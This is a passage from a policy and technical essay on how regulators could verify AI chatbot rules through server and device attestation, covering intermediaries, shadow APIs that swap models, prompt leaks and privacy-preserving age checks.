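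The checks that protect the customer run in a proxy, a separate program on the customer's side. The proxy makes similar checks against an approved policy and sends the prompt only if they all pass. On AMD machines, the proxy examines the processor's evidence itself and asks NVIDIA's service to check the GPU. On Intel machines, it relies on Intel's checking service for a signed result that is valid for only a few minutes. Customers can rebuild the published software to confirm that its measurements match the policy.

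Tinfoil runs its check in the user's browser. Servan-Schreiber and Berra (2025) explain in *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil* that the original checking program was about 80 megabytes and sometimes made the page take more than 15 seconds to load. They replaced it with a version just under 50 kilobytes, which makes it practical to check the server whenever someone opens the chat.

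Users still have to trust the web server that delivers the smaller program. On almost every visit, that server sends the browser the page's code, including the code that checks the attestation. Someone who took over Tinfoil's web server could send one user a page that skipped the check and copied their prompts. Other visitors would still get the unmodified page, so the attack might go unnoticed.

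Servan-Schreiber and Berra acknowledge this weakness. For now, users of such pages must trust the web server, inspect the code themselves or host the page on their own machine. They must also trust the chip manufacturers and GitHub, whose service builds Tinfoil's software.

The planned remedy is WEBCAT, a browser extension from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Before a page runs, the extension compares the page's code with a signed list of approved files and blocks the page if they don't match. The list of authorised signers comes from a public ledger, so the web server can't approve its own changes unnoticed. Tinfoil was still working on adding WEBCAT to its chat service when it last updated its post, in February 2026.

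As with attested server software, someone would still have to read the published code to confirm that it does its job.

### Choosing where to run the check

| Place | Source of the checking code | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web page | The provider, at almost every visit | Nothing to install | The server can send a page that skips the check |
| Web page with a browser extension | The provider, with an independent extension checking the page | Detects unpublished changes | Users must install the extension |
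| Local proxy | Whoever publishes the proxy | Works with existing programs | Users must set it up, and some features may not work |
| Native app | Usually the provider, through app updates | Can check every connection automatically | The provider can release an update that skips the check |

A native app seems best for a public chatbot because people don't have to understand attestation to benefit from it. The provider usually writes the app, so the user still has to trust it to some extent. But an installed app changes less often than a web page, and researchers can examine the copy on their own phones and could compare it with other users' copies.

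A local proxy suits organisations better. A hospital's technical staff could install one and send all the hospital's prompts through it, so that doctors wouldn't need to check anything. The hospital could also choose a stricter policy than the provider's. For example, Cohere's app shows only a warning for outdated Intel firmware, but a hospital could reject it.

The proxy may still limit what people can do. Bednar wrote one for Venice that works with ordinary AI programs, but Venice's encrypted service can't carry the structured instructions that agents use to call tools, so the software has to guess them from the model's text. Bednar found that an AI coding agent worked for a few exchanges and then broke. Users who lose a feature they need may switch back to an unchecked connection.

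Meta, Cohere and Tinfoil explain how their checks work but don't say how many people run them or look at the results. The number probably depends mostly on whether the checks run by default. WhatsApp's app checks the server for everyone who uses Private Processing, while its exportable reports reach only people who turn them on. A browser extension would protect only people who installed it.

For the example rule, a regulator should therefore require the official app to check the server automatically and to send nothing if the check fails. A "verify" button would leave users to run the check and act on the result. For web access, the regulator could require the operator to publish the page's code and support an independent extension, but it should assume that many visitors won't have the extension or any other protection against a malicious page.

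## Apps, resellers and bots between the server and the user

An official app that checks the server does not protect the many people who use AI models through another company's product. For example, Olly is an AI assistant that people text through iMessage. It sends about a third of its messages to open models through OpenRouter (Moustafa, 2026, *So you want to use OpenRouter?*). When Olly requests the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenRouter picks one of about 20 companies to run it, but the user sees only a chat with Olly.

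An intermediary is any third-party app, reseller, router or bot between the server and the user. Olly and OpenRouter are both intermediaries. OpenRouter's *Providers* lists 73 companies that host models for it. OpenRouter processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

### What an intermediary can do to each requirement

Suppose a company builds a homework bot on an attested server that follows the example rule. The company can weaken every requirement without touching the server:

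- (a) *Registered model.* The company can send some questions to a cheaper, unregistered model elsewhere. The attested server's report stays valid because the server never receives those questions.
- (b) *Approved filter.* The filter checks every message that reaches the server, whatever app it came from. But the company can change an answer after the filter has approved it.
- (c) *Count of uses.* The count omits questions that went elsewhere. If the server refers a user to a crisis helpline, it counts the referral even if the bot deletes it.
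- (d) *AI notice.* The company can remove the notice and give the bot a human name and photograph.
- (e) *Age.* The server sees one customer, the company, instead of the individual users. If an employee supplies one proof of age for the whole account, any number of children can use the bot.

Criminals also benefit from hiding who is asking. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying in November 2026 that attackers were running AI agents cheaply on open models or through "illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.

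### Shadow APIs

The best evidence that intermediaries swap models comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security. It studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often in countries the developer doesn't serve. These services use their own accounts with the developer and don't disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes routers that disclose this, such as OpenRouter.

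The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the web addresses of these shadow APIs and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

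Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025. They chose popular services that were open to the public and offered a wide range of models. They tested eight models on each, 24 endpoints in all, and compared the answers with those from the developers' official APIs.

The researchers tested the endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends selected questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. Two services' "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of those services charged the full GPT-5 price.

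Some mismatches were upgrades. For instance, two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers might not mind an upgrade, but it would still break a rule requiring a registered model if nobody had registered the newer one.

The largest drop in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint check. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services used the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. If so, hashing the weights wouldn't have revealed the problem either. A rule that covers medical advice should also set a minimum for reasoning and any other setting that an intermediary can change.

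The services also distorted safety tests. In one test of attempts to bypass safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API but about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher using a shadow API could have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

#### How far the findings go

Fingerprinting gives probable matches rather than proof. On six test endpoints with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed swaps 5% of the time. It could also miss a close imitation of the advertised model. The 45.83% figure applies only to the three services tested, not to the other 14 or to intermediaries in general.

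Poor results also don't prove that a service swapped the model. Moustafa reports that in OpenRouter's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek's service scored 90% on science questions and 81% on a tool-use test, while DigitalOcean's scored 75% and 58%. Moustafa says every host had the same weights but chose its own numerical precision and software. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a lower-precision copy counts as the registered model.

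### Who can read the prompt

Any company that handles a prompt can leak it. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that Dragos's fake secrets revealed three breaches at AI providers, prompt theft, and ignored "zero data retention" settings.

The secrets were unique web links and working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud, so Dragos could tell which prompt someone had read. The leaks, found between July and November 2026, had several causes:

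- *Break-ins.* Attackers stole data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Constantin reports that in the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October.
- *Resellers.* One marketplace sent each request to the cheapest seller, who could record it. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections.
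- *Ignored privacy settings.* One Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. They did so even for about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention".

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) also covers a response from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from requests marked "zero data retention". MiniMax has since disabled this on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. It said it found no sign, apart from the opened links, that prompts or answers had reached third parties in the requests it checked.

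Dragos found that every company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer. A company that handles the text unencrypted could usually change it too, but Dragos's findings don't show that any company did.

Besides dropping three hosts, OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing. It is also checking network routes for hosts that forward requests to third parties, which suggests that even OpenRouter may not know every company that handles its customers' prompts.

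One of the dropped hosts apparently ran models only in TEEs. Miller explains that the breached server was in a developer bypass mode and that the attack also relied on breaking into a system outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the theft if the company had used it properly. An intermediary should therefore check the attestation report before sending a prompt, instead of relying on a "private" label.

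### Different safeguards from different suppliers

An intermediary may also use several suppliers whose safeguards work differently. Ansari treats this as a failure of intermediation, in which a few large suppliers serve thousands of smaller developers. For output filters:

- Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure.
- Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers.
- OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers' software has to call separately.
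- Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for four categories of harm.

These differences affect who can prove that the filter ran. The supplier's attestation report can cover a filter that runs on the supplier's own server, but if the intermediary has to call a separate filter, the report can't show whether the intermediary called it. A bot that switches suppliers to save money might also apply a strict filter to one answer and a lenient one to the next.

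Safeguards for AI agents have the same problem. Ansari found that OpenAI supplies an isolated environment where agents can run code and edit files, while the other three suppliers mostly leave customers to set one up. An attested model server can't show that the customer set it up properly.

The rule should therefore require a filter and specify where it runs and how strict it must be. The regulator could require the model's supplier to run the approved filter by default, so that an intermediary can add a stricter filter but can't turn off the approved one.

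### How many users would have proof?

The share of conversations that pass through the filter can be much larger than the share of users who can prove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of conversations reach attested servers, 60% of those come through the official client, and 20% of those clients check the attestation report. The share with proof is:

$$0.95 \times 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.114$$

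If each user has one conversation and intermediaries don't pass on any proof, 100 conversations divide as follows:

| Route | Conversations | Does the approved filter run? | Does the user have proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official client that checks the report | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Official client that doesn't check | 45.6 | Yes | No |
| Intermediary using an attested server | 38 | Yes | No |
| Any route to an unattested server | 5 | Unknown | No |

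The filter covers 95 in 100 conversations, but only about 11 in 100 users have proof that theirs were filtered. The other 89 or so include the five whose conversations may not have been filtered, and those five can't tell that they differ from the rest.

Attesting the remaining servers would raise the number of users with proof from 11.4 to only 12. Making every official client check automatically would raise it to 57, with almost no effort from users. Raising it much further would require intermediaries to pass on proof too.

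A regulator would struggle even to establish the 95% figure, because attested servers can count the conversations they receive but not those that an intermediary sends elsewhere.

### Which remedies help with which requirements

| Remedy | Requirements it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed answers | Model and filter; partly the count | Someone has to check the signature |
| Notice written into the answer | AI notice | An intermediary can delete it |
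| Attested intermediary | Model, filter and count; partly the notice and age check | Another unattested program can sit in front of it |
| Legal duties on the company offering the product | All five, especially the notice and age check | The regulator has to find the company |
| Test purchases | Model, notice and age check; partly the filter | Tests cover only a sample |

#### Signed answers

If the server signs each answer, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, an intermediary can pass the signature on and the user can check it with a separate program. This check detects changed answers and swapped models. A dishonest intermediary could leave the signature out, so users or their software need to know to expect one.

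Ordinary editing can also break the signature. A bot might shorten an answer to fit in a text message or translate it into another language. It would then need to link to the original signed answer, which few users would open.

Intermediaries often add their own instructions to the user's message. If the server hashes everything together, the user can't reproduce the hash without seeing those instructions, so the server should hash the two separately. The user could then confirm that the bot passed on the question unchanged, and an auditor could examine the instructions in private. The signed record should also include the reasoning setting, because a change to it may have caused the shadow APIs' poor medical answers.

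Signed answers could also help with the count. If each one included its position in the server's usage log, an inspector could check that the log contained a particular conversation. But the log would still lack conversations that never reached the server.

#### Notices in the answer

The server could write "You are talking to an AI" at the start of the first answer, so that the notice appears even if the intermediary's app has no dedicated place for it. This would help when a company forgets to add a notice, but a company that wants its bot to seem human can delete the sentence automatically.

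Signing the answer doesn't help users much, because someone who checks a chatbot's signature presumably already knows they are talking to a machine. A signed notice is more useful to an inspector, who can compare the original with what the bot displayed and show that the intermediary removed the notice.

Suppliers also don't always know whether a person will read the server's answer. The notice would be a nuisance in computer code or in a spreadsheet that another program processes. Suppliers could let business customers turn it off for such uses, but a dishonest chatbot company could use the same option.

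#### Attested intermediaries

A regulator could require the intermediary to run its own software in a TEE. An auditor would confirm that this software sends every message to an attested server, returns the answer unchanged and adds the AI notice. The model's supplier could then refuse requests from intermediaries without a valid report. The proof that covers the model, filter and count would then also cover everything that passes through the attested software.

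To enforce the age requirement, the software could demand proof of age from each user instead of relying on the company's account, though a user could still get around this with a borrowed phone. Attestation could prove that the notice got as far as the intermediary's server, but not that the user saw it, since the app could hide it afterwards.

The server in the Proof-of-Guardrail test cost about $138 a month, so computing costs shouldn't be a major obstacle. Reviews and updates would probably cost a small company more than the server. A dishonest company could put another program between its attested software and its users, so the regulator would still need to check the finished product.

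Routers and resellers that only forward messages can take the simpler option of carrying prompts and answers that the user's client and the attested server have encrypted for each other.

The encryption has to protect the answer as well as the prompt. Miller describes a service that sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted message. The reseller could have replaced that key with its own and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed this flaw. Full encryption also doesn't suit bots like Olly if they need to read messages to add instructions or use tools.

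#### Duties on the company offering the product

The company that offers a chatbot to the public can be legally responsible for what its users see, even if another company runs the model. Holding that company responsible is the most direct remedy for missing notices and age checks, because it controls the product's design. This remedy also works for companies that don't use attested servers, although the regulator then needs other evidence about the model and filter.

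A regulator could inspect or fine an established business with a name, an address and something to lose. It would struggle to do the same to the operators of most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found, since only one of the 17 had a valid company registration.

Model suppliers could help by checking the identities of business customers and closing the accounts of those that break the rules. Ansari notes that Anthropic already has a documented procedure for slowing, suspending and ending a customer's access. But identity checks designed for a few customers renting large clusters would have to handle huge numbers of small automated requests. A reseller that loses access could also switch to an open model.

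People also disagree about how much to demand of small developers. Ansari cites research arguing that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on model suppliers before regulating downstream developers directly. This approach seems reasonable for technical requirements such as attestation, which many small companies would find difficult. It is less convincing for the AI notice, which takes almost no effort to display.

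#### Test purchases

Inspectors can test a chatbot by buying access as ordinary customers. They can look for the notice, try to open an account without proof of age, and send messages that the filter should block. These tests cover the finished product, so they work no matter how many companies are behind it.

To check the model, an inspector could adapt the procedure that Zhang and colleagues recommend for auditors:

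1. Send at least 24 fingerprinting questions. Flag the service if its answers match the wrong model or are more than 1.25 times as far from the reference as the official API's answers.
2. Use a statistical test to compare a larger set of answers with the official ones.
3. Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions and flag large variations in accuracy or speed.
4. Check who owns the service and whether the company is registered.

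A flag should lead to further investigation, not an automatic fine. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 services, of which 50 swap models (another invented figure). With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for LLMmap, the first step would catch about 47 of the 50 but also flag about 28 honest services, so more than a third of the flagged services would be honest. Repeating the test would remove many false alarms if the errors were random, but an honest service with unusual software might fail every time.

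Inspectors should also repeat their tests without warning, because a service can switch models the day after it passes. They should use ordinary accounts and vary their questions so that the service can't recognise the tests. They could plant fake secrets in their prompts, as Dragos did, which would show whether someone had read and used a prompt, but not whether the filter had run.

If a service fails repeatedly, the regulator could require it to produce signed answers to new questions that the inspector chooses. An honest service that uses an attested server should be able to do this. If a service's supplier doesn't offer attestation, the regulator would have to examine the service's bills and request logs instead.

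## Attesting the user's device, and what remains at the screen

An attested server could serve only approved apps on approved devices. It would give no answers to a company's own app that left out the AI notice, or to a copy of the official app from which someone had removed it. The server would need device attestation, in which the user's phone or computer sends signed evidence about itself and the app.

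For the example rule, the procedure would be:

1. The regulator reviews a version of the official app, confirms that it displays the notice, and approves it.
2. When a user opens the app, the server sends it a nonce.
3. The app returns signed evidence that covers the nonce, the device and the app.
4. The measured software on the server checks the evidence and refuses the session if the app or device isn't approved.

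The server's own attestation report covers the code that makes this check, so the regulator can confirm, without examining anyone's phone, that the server turns away unapproved apps.

### How phones attest

Google offers Play Integrity for Android apps. An app requests a check, Google's servers assess evidence from the phone, and the app passes the signed verdict to its own server. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the verdict covers whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google Play recognises, whether the user got it from Google Play, and whether the device is genuine. A hash of the user's request ties the verdict to that request.

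Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels of trust in a device:

- *Basic*: the check ran on a physical Android device. The owner may have replaced the operating system, and Google can't rule out that the device is relaying requests from elsewhere.
- *Device*: the phone runs a manufacturer's certified version of Android, and its bootloader is locked so that it rejects altered system software.
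- *Strong*: the phone meets the "device" requirements and has had a security update within the last year.

These definitions have applied to Android 13 and later since May 2025. Google estimated that the update requirement would reduce the number of "strong" verdicts by about 14.5%, so a regulator that required this level would also exclude ordinary people whose phones are out of date.

With Apple's system, App Attest, an app first creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's chip (*Secure your apps with App Attest*, Apple, 2026). Apple's servers check data from the device and certify the key. The app can then sign later requests with the key without contacting Apple again. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists what the app's server should check, including the app's identity and version, whether it came from the App Store, and a counter that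 exposes reused signatures. App Attest now also works on Macs, starting with macOS 27.

With Android key attestation, the phone's hardware creates a key and a certificate for it, which the service itself checks. The certificate identifies the operating system, its latest security update and the app, according to the GrapheneOS project, which makes a security-focused version of Android. In *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google tells services to follow the chain of certificates to Google's root certificate and check a list of revoked keys. Google began using a new root in February 2026, so a server that trusts only the old one will reject many legitimate phones.

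| | Play Integrity | App Attest | Android key attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Google's servers | The device, with a key that Apple certified | The device's hardware, under Google's root |
| What the server receives | Verdicts on the app, device and account | The app's identity, version and source | The operating system's identity and update level, and the app's identity |
| Who decides which operating systems are acceptable | Google | Apple | The service |

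As with a server, a valid result doesn't show how the software behaves. An operator that writes its own app could release an update that hides the notice and still pass as genuine. The regulator would have to approve every version and compare the released copy with the one it reviewed, because the developer could give different code an approved version number.

### Genuine phones that vouch for bots

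A valid result doesn't always come from the device that presents it. Google warns that large-scale abusers commonly generate valid results on real phones and pass those results to bots. Apple describes a compromised device that acts as a broker for modified apps on other devices. A reseller could keep genuine phones and use them to generate valid results for customers who never use the official app.

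Both companies count attestations to catch this. Google can tell a service roughly how many checks its app requested on a device in the last hour. Apple gives an approximate count of the keys a device has certified for the app over 30 days. Reinstalling the app also raises Apple's count, so Apple advises services to investigate a high number instead of blocking the user outright. Counting makes large-scale abuse more expensive, but a broker with enough phones could keep each one's count low.

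### How many apps use device attestation

In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps for references to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. They downloaded the apps in April 2025, three months after Google shut SafetyNet down. Roughly 90% of the apps in each category referred to neither system. The percentages below come from their counts, and the last column includes apps that also still referred to SafetyNet.

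| Category | Apps | Neither system | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Most banking and government apps that had any attestation code had it for SafetyNet, which no longer worked. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the banking apps either didn't use SafetyNet to protect their main functions or let users in when the check failed. An app that handled the example rule the same way would give the regulator no protection.

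Much of the Play Integrity code in apps came from other companies' software packages. MacDonald and Herwig found the code in 7,323 apps. In 33% of these it was only in third-party packages, in 5% only in the developer's own code, and in 63% in both. The packages often protect their supplier's service, such as a login system or a CAPTCHA, rather than the app itself. Some adoption also seems accidental, since 1,042 of the apps contained Google's library but no code that used it. Finding Play Integrity in an app is therefore weak evidence that its developer chose to turn away modified phones.

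The study has no category for AI apps and doesn't cover iPhones or apps that use Android key attestation directly, so it doesn't show how many chatbots require device attestation. WhatsApp's Private Processing has the app prove that it is a genuine client, but a rule requiring such proof would be a new burden for most Android developers.

### Does device attestation add security or exclude rivals?

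Services have good reasons to check which app is contacting them. Apple gives the examples of a modified quiz app that submits false answers and a game with an added cheat menu. According to MacDonald and Herwig, Google has suggested that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use, though this is the supplier's own figure.

In May 2026 GrapheneOS argued that these systems exist to shut out hardware and software that Apple or Google hasn't approved. It complained that Play Integrity rejects GrapheneOS but accepts phones that haven't had a security update in ten years. GrapheneOS says the real reason is that it doesn't license Google's apps and services, whose terms it considers anti-competitive. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reported on 10 May that neither Google nor Apple had responded publicly.

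Google's documentation partly supports the complaint, because the "device" level doesn't require recent updates. The "strong" level does require them on newer versions of Android, and GrapheneOS accepts that faking this level takes keys leaked from secure hardware. Google also says that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone by itself, since each developer decides how to use the verdict.

Some developers do use it to exclude people. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) cites an email in which Volkswagen's support staff said the company's car-control app didn't support GrapheneOS.

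GrapheneOS's argument about exclusion is convincing, but its claim that the checks provide no useful security goes too far. Even on a phone with old software, the checks make it harder to use a modified app, and they force bot operators to obtain real devices. These benefits don't justify rejecting an operating system that could supply equally good evidence.

A regulator's rule that chatbots must reject every unapproved device would also go further than the suppliers recommend. Google suggests a range of responses, such as limiting what a suspicious user can do or showing them a CAPTCHA. Apple suggests limited access with closer monitoring, and warns that blocking people without a proper assessment may hurt legitimate users.

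The dispute has since become more bitter. *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it* (Simons, 2026) reports a November allegation that Google was threatening phone manufacturers to stop them working with GrapheneOS. GrapheneOS is developing a phone with Motorola.

### Extending device checks to the web

People also use chatbots in web browsers, often on computers without comparable attestation. Google's reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to detect bots, may now show users a QR code to scan with their phone if it detects possible unusual activity, as Android Authority reported. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services to pass. Google calls the method experimental and offers picture and audio tests as alternatives.

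GrapheneOS says its own phones can currently pass if the user has installed Google's services. It worries that Google will later require hardware attestation, which would let websites demand an approved phone even from someone using a Linux computer. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that the check will make it easier for services to block people who use alternative versions of Android.

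The QR check wouldn't help with the AI notice in any case. It shows that the user has access to a suitable phone, but the chat is in a browser on the computer, where an extension could hide the notice.

In 2023, Google proposed a more direct check called Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request an attestation of the visitor's device and software. *WEI?*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists the claimed benefits, which included detecting bots, fake login pages and cheating in games. EFF accepted that there was arguably some truth in these claims, but objected mainly that websites would lock out browsers and operating systems they disliked.

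Google's engineers had considered making Chrome withhold the attestation on a small percentage of devices, so that websites couldn't require it. EFF replied that many websites would accept the loss of those visitors. Google (2023) said in November that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. It planned to test a narrower system for media players embedded in Android apps.

Checking browsers could also harm people who change web pages for good reasons. EFF notes that some people with photosensitive epilepsy or poor contrast vision use add-ons to make pages safe or legible. If a chatbot website accepted only unmodified browsers, they might be unable to read the notice.

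#### The trusted-computing debate

The argument dates from the early 2000s, when computer companies proposed "trusted computing", a set of hardware changes that included remote attestation for PCs. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, accepted that the hardware would improve security but warned that it would let other companies enforce policies on a computer against its owner's wishes. The Linux news site LWN noted that Schoen had no real problem with most of the technologies but objected to attestation.

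In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting owners decide what their computers attest to, even if it isn't true. A website that required a particular browser could then no longer tell which visitors were using it.

This would also make attestation useless against a dishonest owner. A reseller could use the override to pass off its own machines as phones running the official app, and a teenager could use it to hide changes to an age-checking app. A regulator therefore can't have both a reliable device check and the freedom that Schoen wanted for owners. Losing that freedom is easier to justify for a narrow purpose, such as protecting proofs of age, than as a condition for every conversation with a chatbot.

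### Accepting other secure operating systems

Rule-makers could at least avoid giving Google and Apple the final decision. GrapheneOS proposes that Android services use key attestation directly:

1. Check the certificates and the list of revoked keys.
2. If the phone runs its manufacturer's system, accept that system as before.
3. If it runs another system, compare the fingerprint of that system's start-up key with a list of accepted systems.
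4. Check that the app is genuine.

GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of its fingerprints for about twenty Pixel phones and tablets, leaving out devices that no longer receive proper security updates. The service would still rely on Google's root and revocation list, but it wouldn't need Google's servers for each check. heise online's *Too much Google* reports that Daniel Micay, a GrapheneOS developer, recommended the same method for the EU's age-verification app. The method should work on phones launched with Android 8 or later, although GrapheneOS admits that some low-quality phones have faulty versions of it. For those phones, a service could fall back on Play Integrity.

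The proposal seems right for anything the law requires people to use, but someone still has to decide which systems to list. A regulator could publish criteria, such as prompt security updates and a verified start-up, and let any project apply. This would be like specifying security properties instead of brands for data-centre chips. GrapheneOS itself distrusts new gatekeepers and opposes Unified Attestation, a rival scheme that several European companies support.

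People whose operating system lets them alter any program would remain excluded, because they could change the approved app after it passes the check. A regulator could still let them reach the chatbot through a website, with the notice written into the first answer.

### What stays unproved when every device attests

If every phone and computer had perfect attestation and ran only approved apps, the regulator could be confident that the server sent the AI notice and that the app displayed it.

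Another app might still cover the notice. Play Integrity can warn a service about apps that could draw over the screen, record it or control the device. But some of these apps have legitimate uses, such as reading the screen aloud to a blind person, so a service shouldn't block them all.

Even a notice in plain view can go unread. The app could require a tap before the first answer, but the tap would show only that someone touched the screen. People who see the same message every day will probably dismiss it without thinking. A regulator would learn more by giving the app to a sample of users and asking them afterwards what they thought they were talking to.

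It is also hard to show who is typing. As with FIDO logins, a fingerprint check at the start of a session doesn't show who uses the phone afterwards. Checking again every few minutes would leave less time for someone else to use it undetected, but would make the chatbot tiresome to use. Constantly watching the user through the camera would be worse, because it would create the surveillance that attested servers are supposed to avoid.

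A user's purpose is even harder to verify. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about a fatal dose. A hospital login might prove that someone is a nurse, but not why they were asking. If a rule allows certain answers only for research or medical care, the regulator will have to rely on the user's employer, records of past conduct and investigations after something goes wrong.

Once an answer is on the screen, the user can copy it even if the app blocks screenshots, by photographing the display with a second phone or retyping the text. The person who receives the copy gets no attestation report and may not know that an AI wrote it. Retyping removes any machine-readable mark in the file's metadata. Marks hidden in the choice of words can survive retyping, but a thorough rewrite may remove them. If an answer is too dangerous to spread, the filter has to stop it before it leaves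 the server.

### Trusted paths and trusted displays

Security engineers have long tried to protect the connection between a person and a program. A trusted path is a connection that other software can't read, change or imitate. A trusted display is a screen, or part of one, that only protected software can draw on. downes.ca's *Who Controls Your Computer?* (2003) lists secure input and output, along with remote attestation, among the four parts of Microsoft's trusted-computing plan. Schoen agreed that PCs needed better protection from programs that record keystrokes or capture the screen.

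These ideas work well for approving a payment. Suppose a bank gives a customer a small device with its own screen and button. The device displays the payee and the amount, and if the customer presses the button, it signs them:

$$s = \text{Sign}_k(\text{payee} \,\|\, \text{amount} \,\|\, n)$$

Here $k$ is the device's private key and $n$ is a nonce from the bank. Malicious software on the customer's computer can request a different payment, but it can't change what the device's small screen shows or press the button. The customer already knows whom they want to pay, so they can spot a mistake. The bank won't send money without the right signature.

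A conversation with a chatbot is much harder to protect in this way. An answer may be a thousand words long, and the user often asked because they didn't know what it should contain. Usually the user has nothing to approve, and nobody in the bank's position can stop them from acting on bad advice. A trusted display could guarantee that the words on the screen match the ones the server sent, which would expose an intermediary that had changed them. But the user could still misunderstand the answer or believe something false.

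Some moments in a conversation resemble a payment. If an AI agent proposes to buy a plane ticket, a trusted display could show the airline, date and price and ask the user to confirm. It could also show the AI notice before a first conversation. The user's confirmation would be better evidence than an ordinary tap, because no other app could have covered the notice or faked the response. California's reminder to minors every three hours is less suitable, because people who confirm the same thing repeatedly soon do it out of habit.

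### Proving the user's age

Device attestation doesn't reveal anyone's age, so the server still needs separate evidence. The main choices reveal different amounts about the user:

| Method | What the service receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own statement | A birth date or a ticked box | Children can lie |
| Age bracket from the phone or app store | A bracket such as "over 18" | The bracket belongs to the account, and a child may be using it |
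| Facial age estimation | An estimate, and sometimes a photograph | Errors are common for people close to 18 |
| Identity document and matching photograph | Usually a name, birth date and face | The service may store sensitive records |
| Private proof of age | Confirmation that the user is over 18 | Users can lend or sell their proofs |

Identity documents make sense when a service needs to know who a customer is. For example, a developer might give only named researchers access to a model that could help design pathogens. A public chatbot needs only a yes-or-no answer, and asking for documents could link people's names to their personal questions.

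With a private proof, an issuer such as a government office checks the user's identity once and puts a signed statement on their phone that the holder is over 18. The chatbot's server checks the signature without receiving the user's name, and the issuer doesn't learn which chatbot the user visited.

If the phone presented the same signed statement every time, services could compare their records and recognise the user. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of statements and having the phone use each one only once. Alternatively, the phone can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid statement without revealing it.

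The EU's age-verification app is an early attempt to provide such proofs. Its developers' site, ageverification.dev, described a 2025 release that established age using electronic identity cards. Batch issuing and device checks through Play Integrity and App Attest were among the features still to come.

Device checks help here because the phone can keep the proof's secret key in hardware. Without this protection, one adult could publish the key for any teenager to use. But the checks also bring back the dispute over excluded phones, and someone who legally needs proof of age can't simply choose another supplier.

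Anna Seddigh, a co-founder of the app's developer, Scytales, responded that Play Integrity was only one way to verify a device and that the app would probably support key attestation too, Biometric Update reported. Governments that adapt the app should support key attestation, so that people with secure phones that Google hasn't approved can still prove their age.

Strong privacy makes lending harder to detect. If nobody can connect two proofs from the same phone, an adult could approve accounts for a whole school class without any service noticing. The issuer could limit each person to, say, 30 proofs a month. Each adult could then approve at most 30 accounts a month, but an adult who had to prove their age for every session might run out.

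Shared accounts are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a parent proves their age when setting up a chatbot on the family tablet. If the server accepts that proof for the life of the account, it will also accept every child who picks up the tablet. Asking for a new proof each session won't help if the tablet supplies it automatically. The app should therefore ask for a face or fingerprint before it uses the proof. This keeps children out as long as only adults have enrolled theirs on the tablet.

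A parent can still unlock the tablet and hand it to a child. Punishing the operator for that would be unfair, since no reasonable check would have prevented it. The regulator could instead hold the operator responsible for demanding a sound proof and for acting on clear signs that a child is using the account, such as a message that mentions being in fourth grade. Software has to analyse the conversation to find such signs, so an auditor should confirm that the analysis happens inside the attested server and that the operator can't read the messages.
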